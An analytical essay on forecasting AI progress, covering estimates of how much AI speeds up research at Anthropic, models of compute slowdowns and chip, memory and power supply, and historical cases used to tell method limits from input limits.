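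A continued rise in the slope would be evidence for AI assistance, since better models would keep speeding up the research that produces them. A constant slope would be harder to interpret. Cotra argues that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI would have to help more every month to hold the faster pace.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

Researchers are only one input to progress. Training compute contributes separately, and new ideas need experiments as well as people. So AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

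Cotra works through this in two steps. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, so that

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

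With experiment compute unchanged, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Since ideas also get harder to find, she guesses the present figure is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

Ryan Greenblatt had used slightly different exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. There he thought it very unlikely that staff were working four times as fast. If they were, algorithmic progress would speed up by a factor of 4^0.55, or 2.14. When algorithms make up about two-thirds of progress and training compute the rest, the total speeds up by

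(2 × 2.14 + 1) / 3 = 1.76

which matches his estimate of about 1.75. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

### Experiment compute and the 80 per cent

All of these calculations hold experiment compute to its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that Anthropic stayed on that trend. If AI lets researchers write and launch many more experiments, the company has a strong reason to give them many more chips. METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because the final training run is only the last step in developing a model, as Denain and Wu of Epoch AI explain. Companies first use compute to try out ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release.

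Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's exponents:

software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The table shows what would happen if AI multiplied the researchers' labour by four and Anthropic also gave them extra experiment compute, beyond the growth it would have had anyway. Shares are on a logarithmic scale, and the last column applies if METR's 80 per cent includes both the labour and the extra compute.

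| Extra experiment compute | Gain from labour | Gain from compute | Total gain | Labour's share | AI's share of the acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 1 | 2.14 | 100% | 80% |
| 2 times | 2.14 | 1.37 | 2.93 | 71% | 57% |
| 4 times | 2.14 | 1.87 | 4 | 55% | 44% |

The bottom row is Tadepalli's case, in which compute grows in proportion to labour and AI's share falls to 44 per cent. The shares do not depend on starting with a fourfold gain, so a tenfold increase in both inputs would give the same result.

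Tadepalli's conclusion depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added. With a fourfold gain in labour, AI's share drops below half only if experiment compute grew to at least about 2.8 times what its usual growth would have produced. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending was growing about fourfold a year, close to the rate at which frontier training budgets were already growing. So Anthropic would probably have had to take that much extra experiment compute from training runs or from serving customers, both of which are valuable to the company. A result between the middle and bottom rows seems most likely, but only Anthropic has the figures.

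If experiment compute did grow, the researchers' own speed-up was also smaller than Cotra estimates. Under her formula, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast takes about six times the labour if experiment compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times the labour if compute rises by the same factor.

The dispute is partly about which comparison the 80 per cent describes. Without AI assistance, Anthropic would have had little use for the extra experiment compute, because its researchers could not have written enough experiments to fill it. Compared with a company without AI, the whole gain is therefore due to AI. If a regulator had frozen experiment compute, nearly half of the gain in the bottom row, measured on the logarithmic scale, would have disappeared. Each input contributes more when the other is plentiful, so no single division of the credit fits both comparisons. Tadepalli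 is interested in the second comparison, and concludes that his figures strengthen the case for rules restricting research compute.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment on how much a newer model speeds up research. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

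Random assignment removes one problem with staff reports, since neither group could choose the better tool. But the pilot covered one task with a clear score, and it compared two AI models instead of AI with no AI. Choosing which research ideas deserve an experiment is a different skill, which the script did little to test. If METR also varied how much computing each participant could use, the same design could estimate the two exponents that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt.

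## Forecasting a slowdown in computing power

If faster AI research depends partly on how many chips researchers can use, a forecaster needs to know how long the supply of computing power can keep growing. In November 2025, while compute was still growing quickly, Whitfill and colleagues worked out how much a future slowdown would delay growth in METR's time horizons.

### From compute growth to longer tasks

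They start from the formula in the introduction, capability = (A × C)^g, with the time horizon as the capability. They then add an account of where A, the quality of the algorithms, comes from. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so the yearly improvement depends on experiment compute, E:

improvement in A per year = constant × A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate:

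growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

If E stops growing while A keeps rising, the fraction shrinks and progress slows. For A to grow steadily, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

An estimate for OpenAI puts λ / β at about 0.95, so doubling experiment compute eventually makes algorithms about 1.9 times as efficient. Putting this into the growth formula gives

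growth of time horizon = g × (growth of C + 0.95 × growth of E)

If training and experiment compute both grow by 2 doublings a year and g is 0.454, the time horizon grows by 0.454 × 3.9 = 1.77 doublings a year. That is one doubling every 6.8 months, close to METR's original figure of about seven months. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, the horizon doubles about every 14 months. The main result is that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute.

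The result depends more on the assumed equations than on the data. From 2019 to 2025, compute and time horizons both followed nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but so would anything else that grew at a steady percentage rate, such as staff numbers. The two trends are therefore not evidence that one caused the other.

Whitfill and colleagues did test one prediction, that g is the same at every scale, using the comparison of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models described in the introduction. They inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and METR ran the Llama models on its own tasks less carefully than usual. A curve that could flatten explained 97.2% of the variance, compared with 94.9% for the best straight line.

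### Why the delays grow

To turn this into dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. They assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the pace of the final projected year. On this path, compute stays near its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

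AI systems that complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later arrives one year late, and one due four years later arrives four years late.

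Small changes in the fitted curve have a large effect on the forecast. When the researchers let g fall with scale, to match the slight flattening at the top of the Llama and Qwen chart, the delay to one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

The forecast has already proved too low for 2026. It had compute following its old trend until 2028, so time horizons should have stayed on their old trend this year. But in April, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at at least 16 hours, far above that trend. A working month of 167 hours is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons would reach a working month in spring 2028, about when the compute slowdown was due to begin.

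### If AI can do the research

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately left researchers out of their equations because they thought compute might be the main bottleneck. Their model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms make the AI systems better researchers, and progress speeds up without any new chips.

An appendix to their paper adds human labour, L:

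growth of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of L)

OpenAI's staff had been growing about 1.6-fold a year. If staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, growth in time horizons would fall by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so continued staff growth would hardly change the forecast.

AI staff could change this forecast completely. Suppose compute growth falls from 2 doublings a year to 1. Under the same equation, research labour would have to grow nearly sevenfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep progress at its old speed. No company could hire people that fast. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Spending on agents is a poor measure of useful research, and the output may be growing far more slowly, but sevenfold annual growth in research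 labour no longer looks impossible.

The equation also gives a rough condition for progress to sustain itself without growth in compute. Each doubling of A would have to multiply effective research labour about threefold, since 2^(1 / (0.95 × 0.67)) is about 3. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed to run models as well as to train them, a doubling of A might let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each researcher would then also have to become about one and a half times as productive.

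There are two reasons to doubt that AI labour could fully replace missing chips. First, AI researchers also run on chips, so a shortage limits their number. Second, the equation assumes that labour can always make up for scarce experiments at a fixed rate. If researchers need a minimum amount of compute to test each idea, extra AI researchers will mostly wait for compute.

METR found that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, which is evidence against the purely compute-based version. Tadepalli suspects that the company also increased its experiment compute much faster than usual. If it didn't, some of the speed-up came from an input that this version leaves out.

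### When a shortage looks like a lack of ideas

A compute slowdown might also make researchers look as if they had run out of ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* traced most of the measured gains to two changes whose value grows with scale, so those gains could slow if compute growth did.

Its researchers removed other well-known improvements one at a time from a small Transformer and found that most had less than doubled training efficiency. In a small model, all the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The researchers estimated that the total gain since 2012 was about 3,360-fold for training runs of about 10^22 operations, a common size in 2023, but might be only 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations.

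At a laboratory limited to small runs, algorithms would therefore improve more slowly than hardware, which would improve about 32-fold in a decade under Moore's law.

The choice of comparison can create the same illusion. A series of ever-larger Transformers using mixture of experts, a later efficiency technique, appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs. It shows no improvement when compared with ordinary Transformers, because the technique gives the same twofold gain at every size. The 63 per cent comes from growing compute, which widens the Transformers' lead over LSTMs. If compute stopped growing, that figure would fall to zero, even if researchers were inventing as much as before.

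A shortage of computing power also makes good ideas harder to find. A method that does worse than others in small tests but would do better in large ones looks like a failure to researchers who can run only small tests.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the figures for large runs are extrapolated. The researchers also had little published guidance on how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But when they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25 per cent either way, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

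Without a giant run, a laboratory can check for gains that appear only at larger scale by training each rejected method and the standard one at three or four sizes and seeing whether the gap between them changes. If a rejected method steadily catches up as models grow, more compute might make it competitive, whereas a constant gap suggests that it was a weaker idea. Scale-dependent gains also mean that a slowdown in compute would affect progress sooner than the time-horizon equations imply. Smaller training runs would immediately lose part of the benefit of existing algorithms, before the loss of experiments had slowed the search for new ones.

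### CSET's forecast of 2022

People have forecast a shortage of compute before. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined what it would cost to continue that trend at 2021 prices.

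| Date | Cost of the largest model on the trend | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | more than US GDP | |

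If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of continuing the trend would still reach US GDP, with a delay of only 11 months. Chip supply was as big a problem, because by the end of 2025 training one model would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also expected traffic between chips to slow the largest runs. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

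Epoch AI later found that growth in frontier training compute slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018, though the break could have come more than a year earlier or later. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest model of March 2023 would have taken about 1.8 × 10^27 operations to train, some 90 times the outside estimates for GPT-4.

Lohn and Musser were less successful at forecasting what would happen next. They expected developers to rely less on scale and more on efficient algorithms and specialised applications. Instead, growth continued at four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put it at fivefold for frontier language models in November 2026. Their cost calculation showed when the old trend would become impossible, but it didn't estimate the new rate, which forecasters of AI progress need. The steady growth in time horizons that METR measured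 began in 2019, after the break, so a sharp fall in the growth of an input didn't prevent years of rapid progress.

### Reasoning models and construction times

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast a different kind of slowdown, in the growth of compute for reasoning training. OpenAI's o3 had used ten times as much of this compute as o1, which came out four months earlier. Reasoning training still used little compute, so a company could increase it quickly by moving chips from other work. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model comparable to o1, used about 6 × 10^23 operations for reasoning training, while the largest training runs overall used more than 10^26. If reasoning training grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close a gap of that size in 7 to 11 months. Its growth would then have to fall to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and progress might slow too.

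Companies don't publish their reasoning compute, so outsiders can't check whether it reached the frontier on time. The predicted slowdown in progress hasn't appeared. According to Trends in AI, the frontier of the Epoch index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's models were improving unusually quickly in 2026. Epoch AI had allowed for this, noting that better data and algorithms might be contributing more to progress than compute.

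There is also a case that reasoning training is limited by its method. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's benchmark data to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning with those from more computing when the model answers. He found that matching the gain from 100 times more computing at answer time typically takes 10,000 times more training. By that rule, increasing training about 170-fold, from DeepSeek-R1's level to 10^26 operations, would help as much as letting the model use 13 times more computing per answer. Ord expects further training increases to become impractical, so that most later gains will come from longer and more expensive answers. A slowdown in reasoning progress would fit both Ord's prediction and Epoch AI's. A company could tell the two explanations apart by giving one model much more of the same training.

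Epoch AI also forecast in 2025 that construction times would slow the growth of compute. A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but larger numbers depend on things that take longer to build.

| Investment in compute | What a company has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
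| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | Build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors are also unlikely to commit to a thousandfold increase at once, so they would build in steps and wait to see the returns on each. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion of computing equipment, growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, or about 2035 with the delays.

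Epoch AI expected delays to slow the trend in compute growth, but so far compute has grown faster than that trend. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI also tracks the capacity of the largest data centre, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The record doubled every seven months, from 80,000 in August 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026.

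The construction schedule beyond that date suggests a slower pace. Epoch AI projected a site of 1.1 million H100-equivalents for July 2026, then no new record until a site of 2 million in October 2027. The largest site projected for January 2028 has 3.7 million. At that pace, capacity doubles about every ten months instead of every seven. A company could still build a large site unexpectedly fast, as Elon Musk's xAI did with its Colossus data centre, which took 122 days. But a site that takes two years to build and will open in early 2028 should already be visible, so the gap may be the first sign of the delays that Epoch AI predicted.

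### Chips, memory, power and money in late 2026

Chip supply is growing quickly, though more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. New capacity is doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at about sixfold. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are within the margin of error and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Shipments of Google's own AI chips, which Broadcom supplies, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

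If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and chip supply grows 2.5-fold, that run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. A run of 10^27 operations over three months takes about 320,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 2 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. From 2 per cent in 2026, the share would reach 100 per cent in a little under six years. This is the CSET calculation with newer numbers, and it has the same weakness, which is that the doubling would have to slow well before then.

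Companies have filled the gap by taking a larger share of the supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, they would have about 80 per cent of it within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require worldwide AI investment to more than double every year.

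Developers have also lengthened their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and everything else stayed the same, a fivefold yearly increase in computing power would fall to about 3.6-fold.

Memory may run short sooner than processing power. To write each token, a chip has to read the model and a stored record of the conversation so far from fast memory. In AI agents' long conversations, this reading limits speed more than the calculations do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing about 3.4-fold a year, and demand for tokens about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it mixes small models with large ones. By November,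 Data Insights reported that raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for agents' work 4.6-fold, which is still less than half the estimated growth in demand. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts high-bandwidth memory at 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found that the scarce item for a new data centre is usually a site that already has a large power connection, completed grid work and permits. Anthropic's partners spread 1.43 gigawatts over five sites belonging to different developers so that they could be built in parallel. A local moratorium on new data centres would make such sites scarcer without affecting the number of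 chips. Developers might move elsewhere, but they would have to wait for power again.

Money doesn't yet seem to be the limit. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google chips for Anthropic, and another $15.2 billion for the five sites. Bogaart and colleagues reported $156.1 billion of capital spending by the largest technology companies in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly what Epoch AI had projected, and expected over $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded that even record spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. However, Epoch AI projected in June that the five biggest spenders would invest more in the third quarter than their operations generated in cash. They would then depend more on lenders, who could change their minds quickly.

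### Prices and delivery dates to watch

Growth in chip sales would slow if compute were in short supply or if developers lost faith in it. Rental prices and delivery times can help distinguish the two causes. If developers want more chips than factories can make, rents rise and deliveries run late. If developers decide that more compute no longer helps, they order less, so rents fall and chips become easy to get.

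| Figure | If supply is the limit | If demand for compute is weakening | Reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for a chip-hour | Rises | Falls | Up about 30% by May |
| Computing power of new chips | Grows more slowly, at higher prices | Grows more slowly, at lower prices | Growing 2.5-fold a year |
| Planned data centres | Open late | Owners cancel them or leave them partly empty | Next record site after July 2026 projected for October 2027 |
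| Interest on loans for chips | Little change | Rises | 5.75% with Broadcom's backing, 8.5% without |

The rent figure is the most useful of these because traders can't easily explain away a rise in the rent on an ageing chip. But better software lets an old chip produce more, so its rent can rise without any shortage. Rents also rise when more customers use AI products, even if researchers would gain little from extra chips. A forecaster of capabilities has more reason to worry that serving customers will become profitable enough for companies to take chips away from training and experiments. Research could then run short of chips while total supply was still growing.

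Prices therefore show that compute is scarce, but not that scarcity is slowing AI progress. Chip rental prices rose in 2026 while capabilities improved faster than before. To blame a stall on compute, a forecaster would also need evidence that growth in training or experiment compute slowed before the stall, and those figures are mostly private.

Large deliveries offer a partial substitute. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and other companies will receive large new sites at different times. If compute is the limit, a company's progress should speed up some months after a big delivery, compared with rivals still waiting for theirs. A speedup at one company would be weak evidence, since new chips often arrive with new methods, but the same pattern across several companies would be hard to explain if the method had run out.

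## What the cases show about telling the limits apart

The table lists thirteen episodes from earlier technologies and from AI. The verdicts are based on what happened afterwards, but the last column includes only evidence available during the episode.

| Case | What slowed | What observers blamed | What ended the stall, or showed there was none | Verdict | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
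| Newcomen's engine, 1720–1770 | Fuel efficiency | Little; few people tried to improve it | Smeaton's proportions, then Watt's condenser | Method | Watt's explanation of the wasted heat |
| Watt's engine, 1765–1776 | The step from model to full size | Badly bored cylinders, lack of money | Wilkinson's boring machine | Input (tools) | The model worked and the large engine leaked |
| Electric factories, 1890s–1919 | Productivity | Price of current, old buildings | Cheap current and new factories | Input (buildings) | Output of new plants against converted ones |
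| Propeller aircraft, from 1939 | Speed | Air reaching the speed of sound | Jets, for aircraft in general | Method | Physics, before speeds slowed |
| Printing chips with light, from 1977 | Nothing | Wavelength of light | Larger lenses, better resists, water | No stall | The optical formula with physical bounds in it |
| Cyc, from 1984 | Progress towards learning unaided | Too little knowledge | Nothing; language models learned from text | Method | Entries per person-year |
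| Go programs before 2006 | Gains from faster computers | Difficulty of judging positions | Monte Carlo tree search | Method | Matches with more and less computing |
| Neural networks, 1970s | Research in general | Theorems about one-layer machines | Backpropagation | Method | A hand-built extra layer solves XOR |
| Neural networks for images, 1990s–2012 | Accuracy against rivals | The method | Graphics cards, ImageNet, new techniques | Both, mostly input | Error rates at several network sizes |
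| Speech recognition, 2000–2010 | Fall in errors | The method | Deep neural networks | Method | Error rate against hours of recordings |
| Pretraining, 2024–25 | Fall in prediction loss | Method, text or chips | Rapid fall in loss in 2026 | Mixed | Rough estimates of training compute |
| Tower of Hanoi, 2025 | Success above seven disks | Reasoning, or token limits | Code tools, or one move per call | Method unaided, input with tools | Position of the first wrong move |
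| Time horizons, 2025 | Growth of METR's estimates | Cost of larger models | Later models far above the forecast ceiling | Brief slowdown, no plateau | Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Observers have wrongly blamed both methods and inputs. Lithography experts and the critics of neural networks in the 1990s blamed methods that still had plenty of room to improve. Cyc's builders blamed a shortage of knowledge, but thirty times as much knowledge did not solve the problem.

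The verdicts also have a weakness, because a new method can end a stall without showing that the old one was finished. More input might also have worked eventually. Go programs with hand-written evaluation, for example, might have caught up with strong players after another fifty to eighty years of faster computers. Calling their stall a method limit is partly a judgment that fifty years is too long to wait.

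### Adding the input and keeping the method

This test has the best record of the five. Ken Thompson used matches between copies of the same chess program to estimate how much faster a machine had to be to challenge the world champion, and he was about right. Similar measurements showed that extra computing did little for Go programs in 2004, and that extra recordings did little for speech recognition in 2003, eight years before a better method arrived.

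The test misleads when the experimenter adds an input that isn't the scarce one. Meta's larger Llama models had more compute but the same text, so their gains flattened, which could be mistaken for a limit of the method. The test also gives little evidence about sizes larger than any tried. Researchers who trained plain neural networks on the computers of the 1990s could not see that errors would keep falling as the networks grew.

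Outsiders can rarely run this test on frontier models because it needs precise measurements of several models that share a recipe and differ only in size. At the elasticity of 0.454 measured on Llama and Qwen models, four times the compute should raise the time horizon 1.9-fold. If the elasticity had halved, the increase should be 1.4-fold. METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 6.5. Testing the smaller and larger models on the same tasks cancels some of that uncertainty, but probably not enough. A hundredfold scale-up would separate the predictions much better, at 8-fold and 2.8-fold, but only a few companies could pay for it.

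### Changing the method and keeping the inputs

Speech recognition gave the clearest result. Trained on the same 309 hours of telephone calls, a neural network made a third fewer errors than the old model. A success like this shows that the inputs were good enough for a better method, but not that the old method was exhausted, which took separate evidence in speech recognition.

A failure shows much less than a success. The Monte Carlo Go program of 1993 played like a beginner, and Transformers have only a modest advantage over LSTMs in small training runs. Anyone who rejected either approach because of those results would have missed one that later beat its rivals.

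The test also requires a working alternative, and during most stalls nobody has one. When one appears, companies often change the inputs at the same time. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o and scored about 15 points higher on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but OpenAI has not published how much compute the reasoning training used.

### Checking whether the inputs slowed first

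METR could use this test at Anthropic because it saw internal figures for training compute, which ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the 2026 speed-up. The public record supports much weaker conclusions. It also shows that growth in an input can slow without progress stalling, as happened with training compute around 2018.

An input can also hold a method back without its supply slowing. Watt's engine needed an accurate cylinder of a size nobody had ever made. Image recognition methods before ImageNet similarly needed far more labelled photographs than anyone had collected. A forecaster who looks only for a slowdown in supply will miss these shortages.

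Outsiders can follow chip sales and the size of data centres, which show a company's total compute but not how it divides that total between training, experiments and customers. Missing data also limits the modelling. Ge and colleagues wanted to split progress into data engineering, algorithms and network design, but too little is public about the leading models, so they used two components instead, base ability and reasoning.

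### Measuring the distance to a bound

Frank Whittle used physics to work out the limits of propellers correctly before aircraft speeds had slowed. This is the most accessible of the tests because anyone with the formula can do the calculation without secret data. But forecasters have often put the practices of their own time into the formula. In 1977, lithography experts treated their lenses and resists as fixed. Watt did the same with steam pressure, and Cornish engines later exceeded his limit.

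A correct bound can also mislead people who apply it too widely, as many readers of *Perceptrons* did.

For AI in general, nobody has a bound to measure against. Some prediction loss will always remain, but researchers don't know how much, or what a model close to that minimum could do.

### Trying another yardstick

Changing the test exposed several false stalls. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in Apple's study had no solution, and METR's suite had only five tasks long enough to challenge the models of 2026. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how the estimates depend more on how analysts process the data as models approach the top of the suite. METR had made a mistake with regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve, and this made recent progress look faster than it was. Correcting it cut the 50 per cent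 time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and those of earlier models by less. A 20 per cent cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

The mix of tasks matters too. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A different selection of tasks of the same length could have changed its horizon considerably.

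Sometimes a suspected measurement ceiling does not explain the result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was about 81 per cent, while the median forecast had been 88. If faulty questions capped the score, the cap was probably higher than 81, because other analyses had put the share of faulty questions at only 5 to 10 per cent, and the models that Epoch AI had tested had between them solved 87 per cent of the problems.

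Outsiders can build a new test more easily than they can train a new model. Building a test is still expensive, though, and its scores can't extend the old trend line unless someone also runs older models on it.

### Why verdicts come out mixed

Two observers can reach opposite verdicts from the same facts partly because they define the method more or less broadly. The mirror-based aligner was near its limit in 1977, but printing with light was not. A language model writing out every move of the Tower of Hanoi reached a method limit at about eight disks, but the same model with a code interpreter did not have that limit. The pretraining recipe of 2024 may have run out while pretraining continued to improve.

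Methods and inputs also change each other's value, as dropout and graphics cards did for AlexNet, so there may be no single way to divide the gain between them.

The cause of a stall can also change, as it probably would have in the neural network stall of the 1970s if researchers had adopted backpropagation sooner. A diagnosis is therefore more useful when it specifies the method, the scale and the period. For example, "Gaussian mixture models, trained on up to 108 hours of news, gain about 1.4 points per doubling of data" is much easier to check than "Speech recognition has hit a wall."

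### How much input would refute the claim?

If a method fails with a given amount of input, its supporters can always say that it needs more, as Cyc's did. No number of failures can refute this claim unless the supporters also say how much input should be enough.

The calculation for Cyc's missed dates also works for amounts of input. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to an input limit and a method limit, and a supporter says ten times the input has an 80 per cent chance of bringing the promised gain. If the gain doesn't appear, the probability of an input limit falls to 17 per cent, assuming that a method at its limit would never show the gain. If the supporter had given any particular tenfold increase a 10 per cent chance, the probability would fall only to 47 per cent.

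Speech recognition shows how an estimate of the data required can help diagnose a slowdown. The 2003 estimate of at least 600,000 hours of recordings did not rule out further improvement from the method, but nobody would collect that much speech for one system, so in practice the field needed something else.

Claims of a method limit also need to be specific enough to refute. Gary Marcus claimed that deep learning was hitting a wall but gave no date or amount, so a later success can't refute his claim, just as a later failure couldn't refute Cyc's supporters. A better claim would be that ten times the pretraining compute, with the same recipe, will raise the Epoch index by less than three points.

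### Technologies that never recovered

Historians mostly write about stalls that ended, because the recovery makes them interesting. A forecaster who learns from steam engines, lithography and neural networks will therefore probably expect recovery too often.

The closest thing to a wider sample comes from The Economist's *Free exchange*, which extended work by the investor Michael Mullany. It used data from Gartner, a consultancy that has spent decades placing technologies on a "hype cycle" of excitement, disappointment and eventual adoption. Only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies completed the cycle, and six in ten of those that fell into the "trough of disillusionment" did not recover. If the technologies that completed the cycle are the same ones that climbed out of the trough, about half of all the technologies fell into it.

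These figures reflect expectations and adoption more than capability. A technology can disappear from Gartner's charts because customers didn't want it, even if it worked well. Gartner also chooses which technologies to list, and leaves out those that never attracted attention. Six in ten is therefore a rough estimate, but it helps correct for histories that cover only the technologies that survived.

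It also matters whether the forecast concerns a method or a capability. Progress in propeller aircraft never regained its earlier pace, but aircraft kept getting faster because jets replaced propellers. Then the airspeed record stalled as well, at about 3,500 km/h. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this to engines reaching their limit and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop something better, which would make it a limit of both method and inputs.

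Progress may also be uneven when nothing is wrong. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) proposed a model called Step And Wait in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, as an alternative to smooth formulas such as Moore's law. In this model, performance jumps and then stays flat for a while. If technologies usually improve this way, a flat stretch of ordinary length is weak evidence for any kind of limit.

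### Predicting a ceiling from a curve

Forecasters often try to avoid these questions by fitting an S-curve and reading off where it flattens. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this usually fails. The standard S-curve, the logistic, grows at the rate

growth rate = k × (1 − level / ceiling)

where k is the growth rate at the start. While the level is far below the ceiling, the bracket is close to 1, and the data contain almost no information about the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten times the current level, growth has slowed to 90 per cent of k. If the ceiling is a hundred times the current level, growth is at 99 per cent. For a quantity that began by doubling every seven months, the difference is between doubling times of 7.8 and 7.1 months. METR's estimates are far too uncertain to separate those.

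The real curve may not be logistic either. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow at a constant rate until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. Before that point, even perfect data could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5.

They also ran a small experiment, estimating the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points in its first half. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88 when they didn't know k and 1.04 when they did. The method did better than it otherwise would have because they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer. Even so, the average estimate was closer when they knew something about the process than when they had only the curve.

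S-curves fitted early tend to put the steepest point near the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. It didn't, and later forecasters have kept announcing an imminent peak. A paper published in July 2020 predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections in total, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Astral Codex Ten also describes UN projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off, and forecasts that repeatedly showed the growth of solar power stopping.

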